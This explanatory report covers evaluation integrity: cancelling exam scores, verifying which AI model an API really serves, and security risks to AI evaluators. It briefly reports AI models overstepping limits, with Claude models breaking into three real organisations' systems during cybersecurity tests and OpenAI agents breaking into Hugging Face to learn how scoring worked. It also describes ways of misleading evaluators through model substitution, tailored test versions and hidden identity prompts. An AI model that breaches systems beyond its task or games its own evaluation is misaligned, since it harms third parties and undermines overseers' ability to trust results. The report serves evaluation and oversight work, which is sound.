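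The tribunal's confidence is compatible with the auditors' concern. If the voice checks were right about 98 per cent of the tests they marked invalid, they would easily meet the balance of probabilities in each case, but they would also have been wrong about roughly 670 tests. A court decides one case at a time, so it can reasonably rely on a method that still harms hundreds of people when a government applies it to tens of thousands.

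An innocent person now has a hard case to make. The Home Office's current instructions to caseworkers, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), cite a 2023 Court of Appeal ruling that sincere and consistent testimony is not enough by itself. If a tribunal clears someone in Britain of cheating and they meet the other requirements, they normally receive six months' permission to stay, during which they must apply for another visa or leave, but this is little help to someone who lost a university place and years of fees in 2014.

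### Before cancelling a score

An exam body can withdraw a score without proving that the candidate cheated. The score is the body's own statement about the candidate's ability, and the body may no longer have good reason to believe it. If candidates can resit promptly and for free, withdrawing scores takes certificates away from cheats while losing honest candidates only some time. The nursing regulator's response to the Yunnik results partly followed this approach.

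A prompt resit is also useful evidence, as the Chicago retests showed. A resit several years later proves much less, because the student's English may have improved or got worse. The Home Office offered no resit to people with invalid results, although they had the most to lose.

Taking away someone's visa or career requires stronger evidence against that person. Before doing so, an exam body or government should:

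- have an independent expert measure how often the method accuses people known to be honest
- look for separate evidence about the individual
- give the accused the original recording or answer sheet, with its date and place, and enough time to get advice
- let someone who took no part in the accusation decide the case, and postpone the penalty until any appeal is over
- record why appeals succeed, and reopen similar cases if they reveal a fault in the method

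In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled on appeals by 39 Russian athletes against Olympic sanctions in the Sochi doping case. It required evidence against each athlete and cleared 28 because that evidence was insufficient. It found enough evidence against the other 11. Some of the 28 may have doped, but proof of a scheme did not establish which athletes had taken part.

Commercial certifiers often give candidates much less protection. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, certifies technology workers and can cancel a result on statistical grounds even after it has issued the certificate. Candidates have 14 calendar days to appeal. AWS won't share the details of its analysis, because cheats could use them to avoid detection.

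That concern is reasonable, but keeping the analysis secret leaves an honest candidate to answer an accusation without knowing the evidence. An independent statistician could examine the analysis in confidence and tell both sides whether it supports the accusation. This would cost more than an internal review, so a certifier could reserve it for candidates who have already passed a supervised resit.

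## How can an evaluator know which AI model it is testing?

An AI evaluator usually reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The evaluator's program sends a model's name and a prompt and receives text in return, but nothing in the text proves which model produced it.

Asking a model to identify itself is not much help. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could often name their family or developer, but fewer than 5 per cent of their answers about details such as size were right. A provider can also add hidden instructions telling a model to give a false name. The researchers used such instructions to make three rival models call themselves LLaMA, and this usually worked.

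### What the name leaves out

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A developer saves many checkpoints of these weights and can switch which one a product name refers to without changing anything the customer sees. A provider can also quantise the weights, storing each number less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

The weights are only part of what an evaluator tests. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions. Filters can block a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. A reasoning setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, keeps track of long tasks and retries failed steps.

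These parts can greatly change a result. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness condensed earlier steps to keep important details available. In another cybersecurity test, the UK's AI Security Institute improved performance by up to 59 per cent by raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and performance was still rising at the highest limit. Two evaluators could therefore test identical weights and honestly report very different scores.

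### Drift, tuning and substitution

The tested model can differ from the named one for innocent reasons. A provider may update its software, move to different chips or adjust a setting, and the answers change. Cai and colleagues set several APIs to choose the most likely token every time, which should in theory make the output repeatable. Over 100 prompts, the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

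Undisclosed tuning is more deliberate. A developer trains a special version to do well on a particular test and then releases a different one, like a manufacturer that sends the laboratory a hand-built sample.

In model substitution, a provider names one model and serves another. A reseller might do this to save money, since a smaller model costs less to run. A developer facing a safety evaluation might instead do it to show the evaluator a safer model than the one it plans to sell.

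An evaluator should try to work out which of these has happened before it accuses anyone. If a company forgot to mention a software update, the evaluator should phone the company rather than accuse it publicly.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

The website LMArena ranks chatbots by having people compare answers from two of them and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Users then discovered that Meta had put a different version on LMArena from the one it had released. This version was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and was tuned for conversation.

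LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version lacked this style. LMArena ranked it below rivals that were months old, Neowin reported.

A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* pointed out that Meta had also openly labelled the model as experimental. LMArena replied that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and promised to update its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible.

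A disagreement over how to interpret the policy suggests that the old rules did not plainly forbid a customised entry. Meta's label, "experimental", was accurate but left out that readers can't use the model that earned the score. Meta had published the weights of the released version, so LMArena could test it independently. With a closed model, LMArena would have had to trust the developer's API to serve the released version.

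### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test of whether an API serves the same model as a trusted copy. In their main experiments, they took 25 prompts from Wikipedia and collected about ten answers to each from both sources. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token.

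Suppose, with invented figures, that two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12.0 positions on average, two answers from the API agree at 12.4, and one answer from each agree at 11.7. The distance between the two sources is:

12.0 + 12.4 − (2 × 11.7) = 1.0

If both sources served the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether 1.0 could be due to chance, the auditor mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random divisions produce a distance of 1.0 or more, the API fails the test at the 5 per cent significance level.

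A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. The median power was 77.4 per cent against models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their text). The test was much weaker against one mild form of quantisation. It detected complete swaps between unrelated models every time, but only about 75 per cent of swaps between some members of the Llama family.

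Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This doesn't prove that Perplexity served another model, since a changed setting could also explain why its answers were less varied than the original's.

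One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose versions all passed. The researchers disclosed this in the paper and published their code and data so others can check the results.

The test needs a reference. An evaluator of a closed model has no copy of the weights, but it can use answers it collected earlier from the API as the reference. The comparison can then show that the model has changed since those answers were collected, but not whether the earlier model was the right one.

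### One wrong answer in ten

Provider substitution is harder to detect when most answers still come from the right model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised model with answers from the original. When one answer in five came from the quantised model, model equality testing detected the substitution only about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms.

Comparing scores on a test runs into the same problem. Suppose the named model passes 80 per cent of the questions and a cheaper substitute passes 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, an evaluator needs about 290 queries to each model:

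7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 290

The 7.85 follows from the chosen significance level and power. If the provider substitutes the cheaper model for only one query in ten, the pass rate falls to 79 per cent, because 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79. The gap is now one point instead of ten, so the evaluator needs far more queries:

7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 25,600

A pass rate loses most of the evidence because it reduces each answer to right or wrong. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead looked for individual answers that the named model would have been unlikely to write. They ran their own copy of the model and calculated the probability it assigned to each token of every answer from the API.

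An honest provider may use a setting that makes answers more or less random, but this shifts all the answers together. The method therefore estimates the setting from the whole batch, allows for it, and counts the answers that still look very improbable. With 200 answers, it raises an alarm if more than about five to eight look this improbable; the limit depends on the model and the type of request. The researchers chose these limits by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

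They tested the method on 26 honest API services, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees. The table shows how often 200 requests, with answers of up to 400 tokens, exposed a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but took one answer in ten from another model.

| Model mixed in | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | About 100% |
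| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

In the last case, when a quarter of the answers were substituted, the chance of detection was still only 7 per cent after 400 requests. This is a serious weakness for safety evaluators, because a developer that wanted to mislead them would probably substitute a neighbouring checkpoint rather than a rival's model.

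The method also raised an alarm in 79 to 99 per cent of audits of a service that openly adds its own system prompt. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the provider what it has changed. The method needs a copy of the weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models unless the developer cooperates.

### What unofficial resellers deliver

Some companies resell access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't offer it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They bought access to eight models from each of three resellers and fingerprinted all 24 by sending each a fixed set of questions and finding the known model whose answers were closest.

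Eleven of the 24 services matched the wrong model. At two resellers, for example, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. When the researchers tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest ones. If that rate applied to the resellers, 24 honest services would produce only about one false alarm. The method missed 5 per cent of substitutions in the trial, compared with nearly 19 per cent for model equality testing.

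Some of the eleven may still be errors. In two cases, the closest match was a larger, more expensive relative of the named model, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A reseller would lose money by making that swap. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of a model's identity, not proof.

A fingerprint match is not enough to show that a reseller's version performs like the original model. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own API. The researchers could not establish the cause. The three services performed almost identically, so they may have shared a supplier or a faulty setting.

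### The right model during the test and another one later

A developer, unlike a reseller, knows when the evaluation is taking place, so it could serve the agreed model to the evaluator's account and later sell customers a different one. None of the tests above would detect the switch if the evaluator ran them only during the evaluation.

Cai and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a provider recognises questions from well-known tests and sends only those to the genuine model. Private questions make this harder, but they don't help if the provider can recognise the evaluator's account.

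An evaluator could save the model's answers from the evaluation, then send some of the same prompts to the released product through ordinary customer accounts, like an undercover applicant at a driving test. Model equality testing could then compare the two sets of answers without access to the weights. A new filter or system prompt could also make the answers differ, so the developer should first list everything it has changed. The evaluator can then investigate any difference that the list doesn't explain.

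### Fingerprints, secure chips and mathematical proofs

Evidence from outputs is always a matter of probability. An evaluator can get stronger evidence if the developer cooperates.

The option that requires the least computation is a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, made with the same kind of hash function that protects exam logs. A model with 70 billion weights stored in two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A computer that reads one gigabyte a second could fingerprint it in under two and a half minutes, and a model ten times larger in under half an hour.

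Matching fingerprints prove that two files are identical, but not that the file produced the answers the evaluator received. They also don't cover the system prompt, filters or harness unless the developer fingerprints those too. Someone independent has to watch the developer make the fingerprint, because otherwise the evaluator is still relying on the developer's word. A mismatch doesn't show whether the change was important.

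Secure hardware can link the file to the answers. The chip runs the model in a protected area, fingerprints the software and weights it loads, and signs the fingerprints with a key that only a genuine chip holds. The evaluator then checks the signature. This process, called attestation, proves that particular software is running particular weights, provided the chip is secure. The evaluator therefore has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer.

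Attestation need not slow a model much. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. The protected chip produced about 3 per cent fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at once, and about 15 per cent fewer with one request at a time. But this was a small model on one chip, and a leading model may need many chips, so the slowdown could be quite different. The developer must also let outsiders inspect the software and know the correct fingerprints, or the evaluator can't tell what the attestation confirms.

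A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. It lets a developer prove that an answer came from weights with a certain fingerprint, without revealing the weights. In principle, a developer could also prove that the fingerprinted model achieved a stated score on an agreed set of questions.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image-recognition model. At that rate, 200 predictions would take nearly six days, and a language model makes a separate prediction for every token it writes. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still described the computation required for large language models as substantial. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues judged in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that both zero-knowledge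 proofs and secure hardware areas probably had to become more efficient before evaluators could rely on them at scale.

Signed records are a more modest option. The developer's server would digitally sign each answer, together with the fingerprint of the weights, the settings and the time, and the evaluator would keep the signed records in a hash-chained log. The signature proves that the developer made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement could still be false, but the developer would find it hard to blame a misunderstanding later. Signing adds very little overhead even for the largest models, so evaluators could reasonably ask for it now, while attestation matures.

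### What evaluators disclose, and when a result expires

In practice, evaluators mostly report what the developer gave them. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, asks for checkpoints as close as possible to the planned release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what a model could do if someone bypassed these protections. It reports which configurations it received and for how long, and discloses when its access was too limited for a proper assessment.

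Reporting standards cover similar details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) calls for the exact model version and the safety measures active during the test. OpenAI also asks for the reasoning setting, tools, harness and budget, where security and confidentiality allow.

OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own coding software. This reduces the risk of underestimating a model that works best in a good harness. But it gives OpenAI control of another part of the test, so the report should record which version of Codex the evaluator used.

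Disclosure helps readers interpret a result, but the evaluator may not have been able to check the details it discloses. Charnock and colleagues say the information evaluators receive about models is limited and often unverifiable. They note that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which left little time to investigate an odd result. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

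Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They recommend that each finding come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails, though this is not an established practice. Under STREAM or SecureBio's rules, a reader can learn which version the evaluator tested, but may still have to work out whether that version is the one now on sale.

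A useful expiry rule would treat each finding separately. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can't design a dangerous virus even without filters, and that its filters block 98 per cent of harmful requests. If the company replaces the filters, the second finding should lapse, but the first can stand because it never depended on them. If the company trains the model further, both should lapse until the evaluator has repeated enough of the tests to know whether they still hold. A better harness or a much larger budget could also undermine the first finding, even if the weights don't change.

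## How could an AI evaluator's staff, accounts or test questions be compromised?

An evaluator can test the right model and still publish a misleading result if someone has bribed its analyst or the developer has already seen the questions. Unlike most driving examiners, AI evaluators also hold material worth stealing for reasons other than changing a test result.

| What the evaluator holds | Who might want it | Why |
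|---|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | Rival developers, governments, hobbyists | To copy it or use it early |
| A version without safeguards | Criminals, hostile states | To get help that the released version refuses |
| The developer's secrets, such as training methods or known weaknesses | Rival developers, hostile states | To save on research or get round the safeguards |
| Private test questions and answers | The developer under test | To raise its score without improving the model |
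| The power to issue a finding | The developer, its investors, its rivals | To get a good result before a launch, or a bad one for a competitor |

Early knowledge of a finding can be valuable too. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic had registered for a stock market listing and that its value could top $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a 1 per cent fall in the share price would cut the company's value by $10 billion, so a trader might pay an analyst well to learn a week early that the evaluator had found a serious flaw. The analyst may find this bribe easier to accept than one for a false finding, because the published report would still be accurate.

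### Seven categories of risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce of evaluators, AI companies and cybersecurity specialists to study the risks of letting outsiders test advanced models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort these risks into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
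- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone with deep access alters the model itself, for example by removing its safety controls.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive information gets out through a mistake.
- Credential compromise: someone gets hold of an evaluator's login and uses it.
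- Access persistence: an account stays open after the job has ended, and someone exploits it.

Google supported the project and AI companies took part in the workshops, which may help explain why the list is mostly about harm to developers. The severity ratings come from published research, reported incidents and expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They also say some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples don't involve outside evaluators. In one of the closest cases, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

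Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse. An evaluator might notice a strange login on an account they use every day, but nobody is likely to notice one on an account left open after the work ended. Leaving access open is most dangerous when the evaluator can change a model's internals or reach the servers that run it.

Suppose an evaluator does 12 two-week jobs a year and uses one account for each. If it closes each account on the last day of the job, it has fewer than one open on average. If it forgets to close them for another six months, it has more than six open on average, and about six of those are no longer needed.

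To guard against stolen logins, the taskforce recommends using multifactor authentication and hardware security keys (small devices that a user must plug in or tap to log in), and giving each account only the access it needs. To guard against forgotten accounts, it recommends making accounts expire automatically, using a checklist when someone leaves, and putting an end date in contracts. The developer and the evaluator should also agree in advance how quickly to report a breach.

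The report divides its controls into 21 groups. It makes the developer alone responsible for eight, including all the technical ones, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for the other 13, leaving none to the evaluator alone. This is sensible for accounts on the developer's own systems, but an evaluator also has email, laptops and a store of test questions that no developer can secure for it. The list of controls also has no entry for model manipulation, although the taskforce regards the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access.

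### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release generally and gave it to about 40 companies so they could strengthen their defences.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen. According to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

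*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. According to the article, the group combined this person's access with information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, and guessed where the model was. So a leak at one supplier seems to have helped the group misuse access at another. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

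Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It said it had found no sign of a breach beyond that environment or in its own systems. The reference to a report suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic had not noticed the access itself.

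Jungco wrote that, as of 22 April, it was unclear which vendor was involved or how extensive the access was. The early reports also don't establish whether the vendor knew its worker's access was being shared, or whether anyone else got in the same way.

The reports describe a vendor, not an independent evaluator. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the contractor's work as evaluation, but AI companies often pay contractors to test models for them, which is a different job from telling the public whether a model is safe. The incident is still relevant because an independent evaluator's staff also log in from outside the developer's offices, and one careless or disloyal person could share that access.

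David Lindner, a security executive at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. A rough calculation supports him. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 86 per cent:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

For an evaluator with ten people on the job, the same calculation gives about 1 per cent. A small staff is therefore an advantage, but less of one if thieves target the evaluator because its staff have the version without safeguards.

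### A mistake in the test environment

An evaluator can also cause serious harm without being attacked or bribed. Irregular, a company that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations, provided exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models had to break into simulated computer systems. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organisations.

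Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth incident, from January. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July but missed some relevant ones. It found them in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, another evaluator, so the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

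The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get, as is usual in such tests, so a configuration error at an evaluator can do more damage than the same error at an ordinary customer. Anthropic said it would check outside partners' infrastructure more rigorously. One simple check would be to have someone who didn't build the test environment try to reach an outside website from inside it before every run.

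### Employees under false names

Someone who wants to steal information could get hired instead of stealing a login. CBS News reported that Anthropic's stock market filing lists the risk that someone could take a job there under a false identity to reach confidential information, and the risk that outsiders could put pressure on genuine employees.

North Korea has placed many remote workers in American companies this way, mostly to earn money for the government. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. At a laptop farm, an accomplice keeps employers' computers plugged in at a US address so that someone abroad can log in and appear to be working from there. In one case, prosecutors said the conspirators used more than 80 Americans' identities to get jobs at over 100 companies. They also said an overseas worker took files from a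 Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Two accomplices have received long prison sentences. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, got eight and a half years in July 2025 for a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 companies. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who supplied stolen identities, got five years in February 2026.

The Justice Department hasn't named an AI evaluator among the victims, but it seldom names them. A worker who only wants a salary would probably prefer a large company with more vacancies, but an evaluator would be more attractive to a government that wanted an early look at a model.

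Ordinary hiring checks are weak against this scheme. KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise online deception, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing wrong because the name belonged to a real American with a clean record. In another case, two Americans who had lent out their identities attended drug tests in place of the overseas workers. They admitted their part in the scheme in November 2025.

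As with a proxy test-taker, the person with the genuine documents may be helping the impostor, so an employer has to compare faces at every stage. A small evaluator that hires remotely could:

- keep a picture from the video interviews, with the applicant's consent
- meet every new employee once, and compare the face with that picture and with an identity document
- hand over the laptop and the hardware key at that meeting instead of posting them
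- phone previous employers on a number from their own website, not one that the applicant supplied
- keep new staff away from unreleased models for the first few months

The meeting might cost $1,000 in travel, which is cheap compared with a year's salary. The evaluator should treat all applicants the same way, since checking only those who seem foreign would be unfair and would miss impostors using American identities. These checks would not stop a genuine researcher who later accepts a bribe or gives in to a threat, so the evaluator still needs to limit each person's access.

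### Keeping the questions private

An AI evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them, whereas an exam body can keep its questions locked away until exam day.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this as a conflict between what each side must hide and what the other side needs. If P is the information a party wants to keep private and R is what it requires from the other, the developer (M) and the evaluator (E) have a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

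P(M) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(M)

An evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer wants to keep to itself, and the developer may want to see the questions its model failed. The researchers argue that most work on secure access has protected the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's.

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, and it also protects any dangerous information in questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer could build a model to suit the scoring method even without seeing any questions. AI agents can also look for the scoring method. METR found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test had mainly sought to understand how the scoring worked.

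One defence is to keep a holdout set that nobody else sees. SecureBio regularly runs models on its holdout sets and compares the results with those on its other questions. Suppose a model passes 80 per cent of 200 older questions but only 60 per cent of 50 equally hard holdout questions. The margin of error on the difference, measured as one standard error, is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.075

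The 20-point gap is about 2.7 times the margin of error, so chance alone would produce one that big less than once in 100 tests. A 10-point gap would be only about 1.4 times the margin of error, which isn't convincing. A holdout set of 50 questions can therefore reveal a large leak but will often miss a small one.

The holdout questions also pass through the developer's API the first time the evaluator uses them. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. An evaluator can retire questions after using them, but experts may need days to write each replacement. A contract that forbids the developer to store the questions takes less work, but compliance is hard to verify.

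A canary string is a long random marker that an evaluator puts in every file containing test questions. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove those files. If a model can recite the marker, it was almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. In 2023, OpenAI left BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, out of its reported results for GPT-4 after finding that parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. BIG-bench carried a canary string, so the marker only keeps questions out if the developer filters for it properly.

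Canary strings work best against accidental leaks. If someone copies a question without the marker, or rewrites it, there is no string to search for. A model may also be unable to reproduce the string even though it trained on a marked file.

SecureBio doesn't give developers its answer keys or scoring information, and reports only overall results. Question-by-question marks would reveal much of the key, because a developer could work out the answer to a four-option question in at most three attempts. Even an overall score reveals a little if the developer can change one answer, run the test again and see whether the total changes, so the evaluator also needs to limit the number of runs. With these restrictions, an honest developer learns less about what to fix, so the evaluator could describe the general kind of failure and share a few retired questions.

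### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The AI developer OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test made up of very difficult mathematics problems, and received the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, published the test in November 2024 and kept most of the problems private. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of them, whereas earlier models had solved under 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only around then, and some of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known about it.

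In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors. Epoch also arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems.

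When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent of the problems. This result isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have allowed its version more computation, and the two tests used different sets of problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the main safeguard was a verbal promise between two organisations that had kept their relationship quiet.

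A developer can also gain an advantage without training on the questions. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 20 per cent of such problems on average, and picks the version that does best on these 300. If chance affected each version's score independently, the winner's score would be about four percentage points too high. A promise not to train on the questions wouldn't cover this, so an evaluator's contract should also forbid using them to choose between versions.

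### What evaluators can borrow from exam bodies

Four controls from the exam industry would work in AI evaluation with few changes, but they don't cost small evaluators the same.

| Control | In an AI evaluation | Burden on a ten-person evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of access | Each account closes on the last day of the job unless someone renews it | Very small |
| Separate accounts | Each person has a personal login for each job, so the log shows who did what | Small |
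| Vetting | The evaluator confirms identity, references and past jobs before giving access | Moderate |
| Two-person release | Two people must approve before questions or findings leave the organisation | Large |

Account expiry gives the most protection for the effort, because the developer can set it when it opens the account and nobody has to remember it later. But the developer should make renewal easy, because some evaluators have had less than a week with a model, and an expired account could cut off a test that needs one more day.

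Separate accounts require little more than a few hardware keys and some extra administration. They also help protect honest staff, because a shared login would put everyone under suspicion after a leak.

Basic vetting is affordable, but government security clearance is much harder to get. A private organisation usually needs a government sponsor, and researchers who aren't citizens may not qualify. An evaluator that required clearance for every job could lose some of its best staff, so it makes sense to require it only for tests that involve classified information.

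Two-person release takes the most time. If an evaluation takes one analyst ten working days and a colleague needs three more to check it properly, checking takes 23 per cent of analysts' time. With eight analysts, that is nearly two full-time jobs. With only ten staff, it is also hard to find a second person who reports to a different manager. A small evaluator could limit full checks to findings that might delay a release or clear a dangerous model, and borrow a checker from another evaluator for those. The developer would have to agree to share its confidential information with the checker.

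The taskforce also proposes that evaluators pass a security assessment before they get access. This is reasonable for a model version without safeguards, but a developer could make the assessment so demanding that only large evaluators pass, or use it to exclude an evaluator whose findings it fears. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on joint security standards. If all developers accepted the same assessment, an evaluator that works with five of them would need to pass only once, and a developer would find it harder to turn away an evaluator that had passed.

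## How independent are the evaluators now working inside AI companies?

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested an AI model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some dangers. Companies use new models internally, often long before release, and a model that acted against its developer could do harm in that period, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test through an API. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the argument. But the July attack on Hugging Face supports the argument, because the problem arose much earlier in development than a final test would have covered.

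Embedded evaluators work inside the company they are judging, with access close to an employee's. They can see far more than outside evaluators, but the company also supplies their desks, laptops and much of their evidence. Their independence therefore depends heavily on the terms they agree with the company.

### What the companies promised

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry on 12 September 2026 to slow the pace of AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

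Six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
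- Each company should embed several organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask only for time-limited redactions, for a short list of reasons such as security and privacy.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
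- Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard, as an example of how to put such conditions in writing. METR, SecureBio and the nonprofit research lab Transluce have used it. Staff from all three signed the letter in a personal capacity, so the letter partly reflects what evaluators want for themselves.

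### Six people from METR

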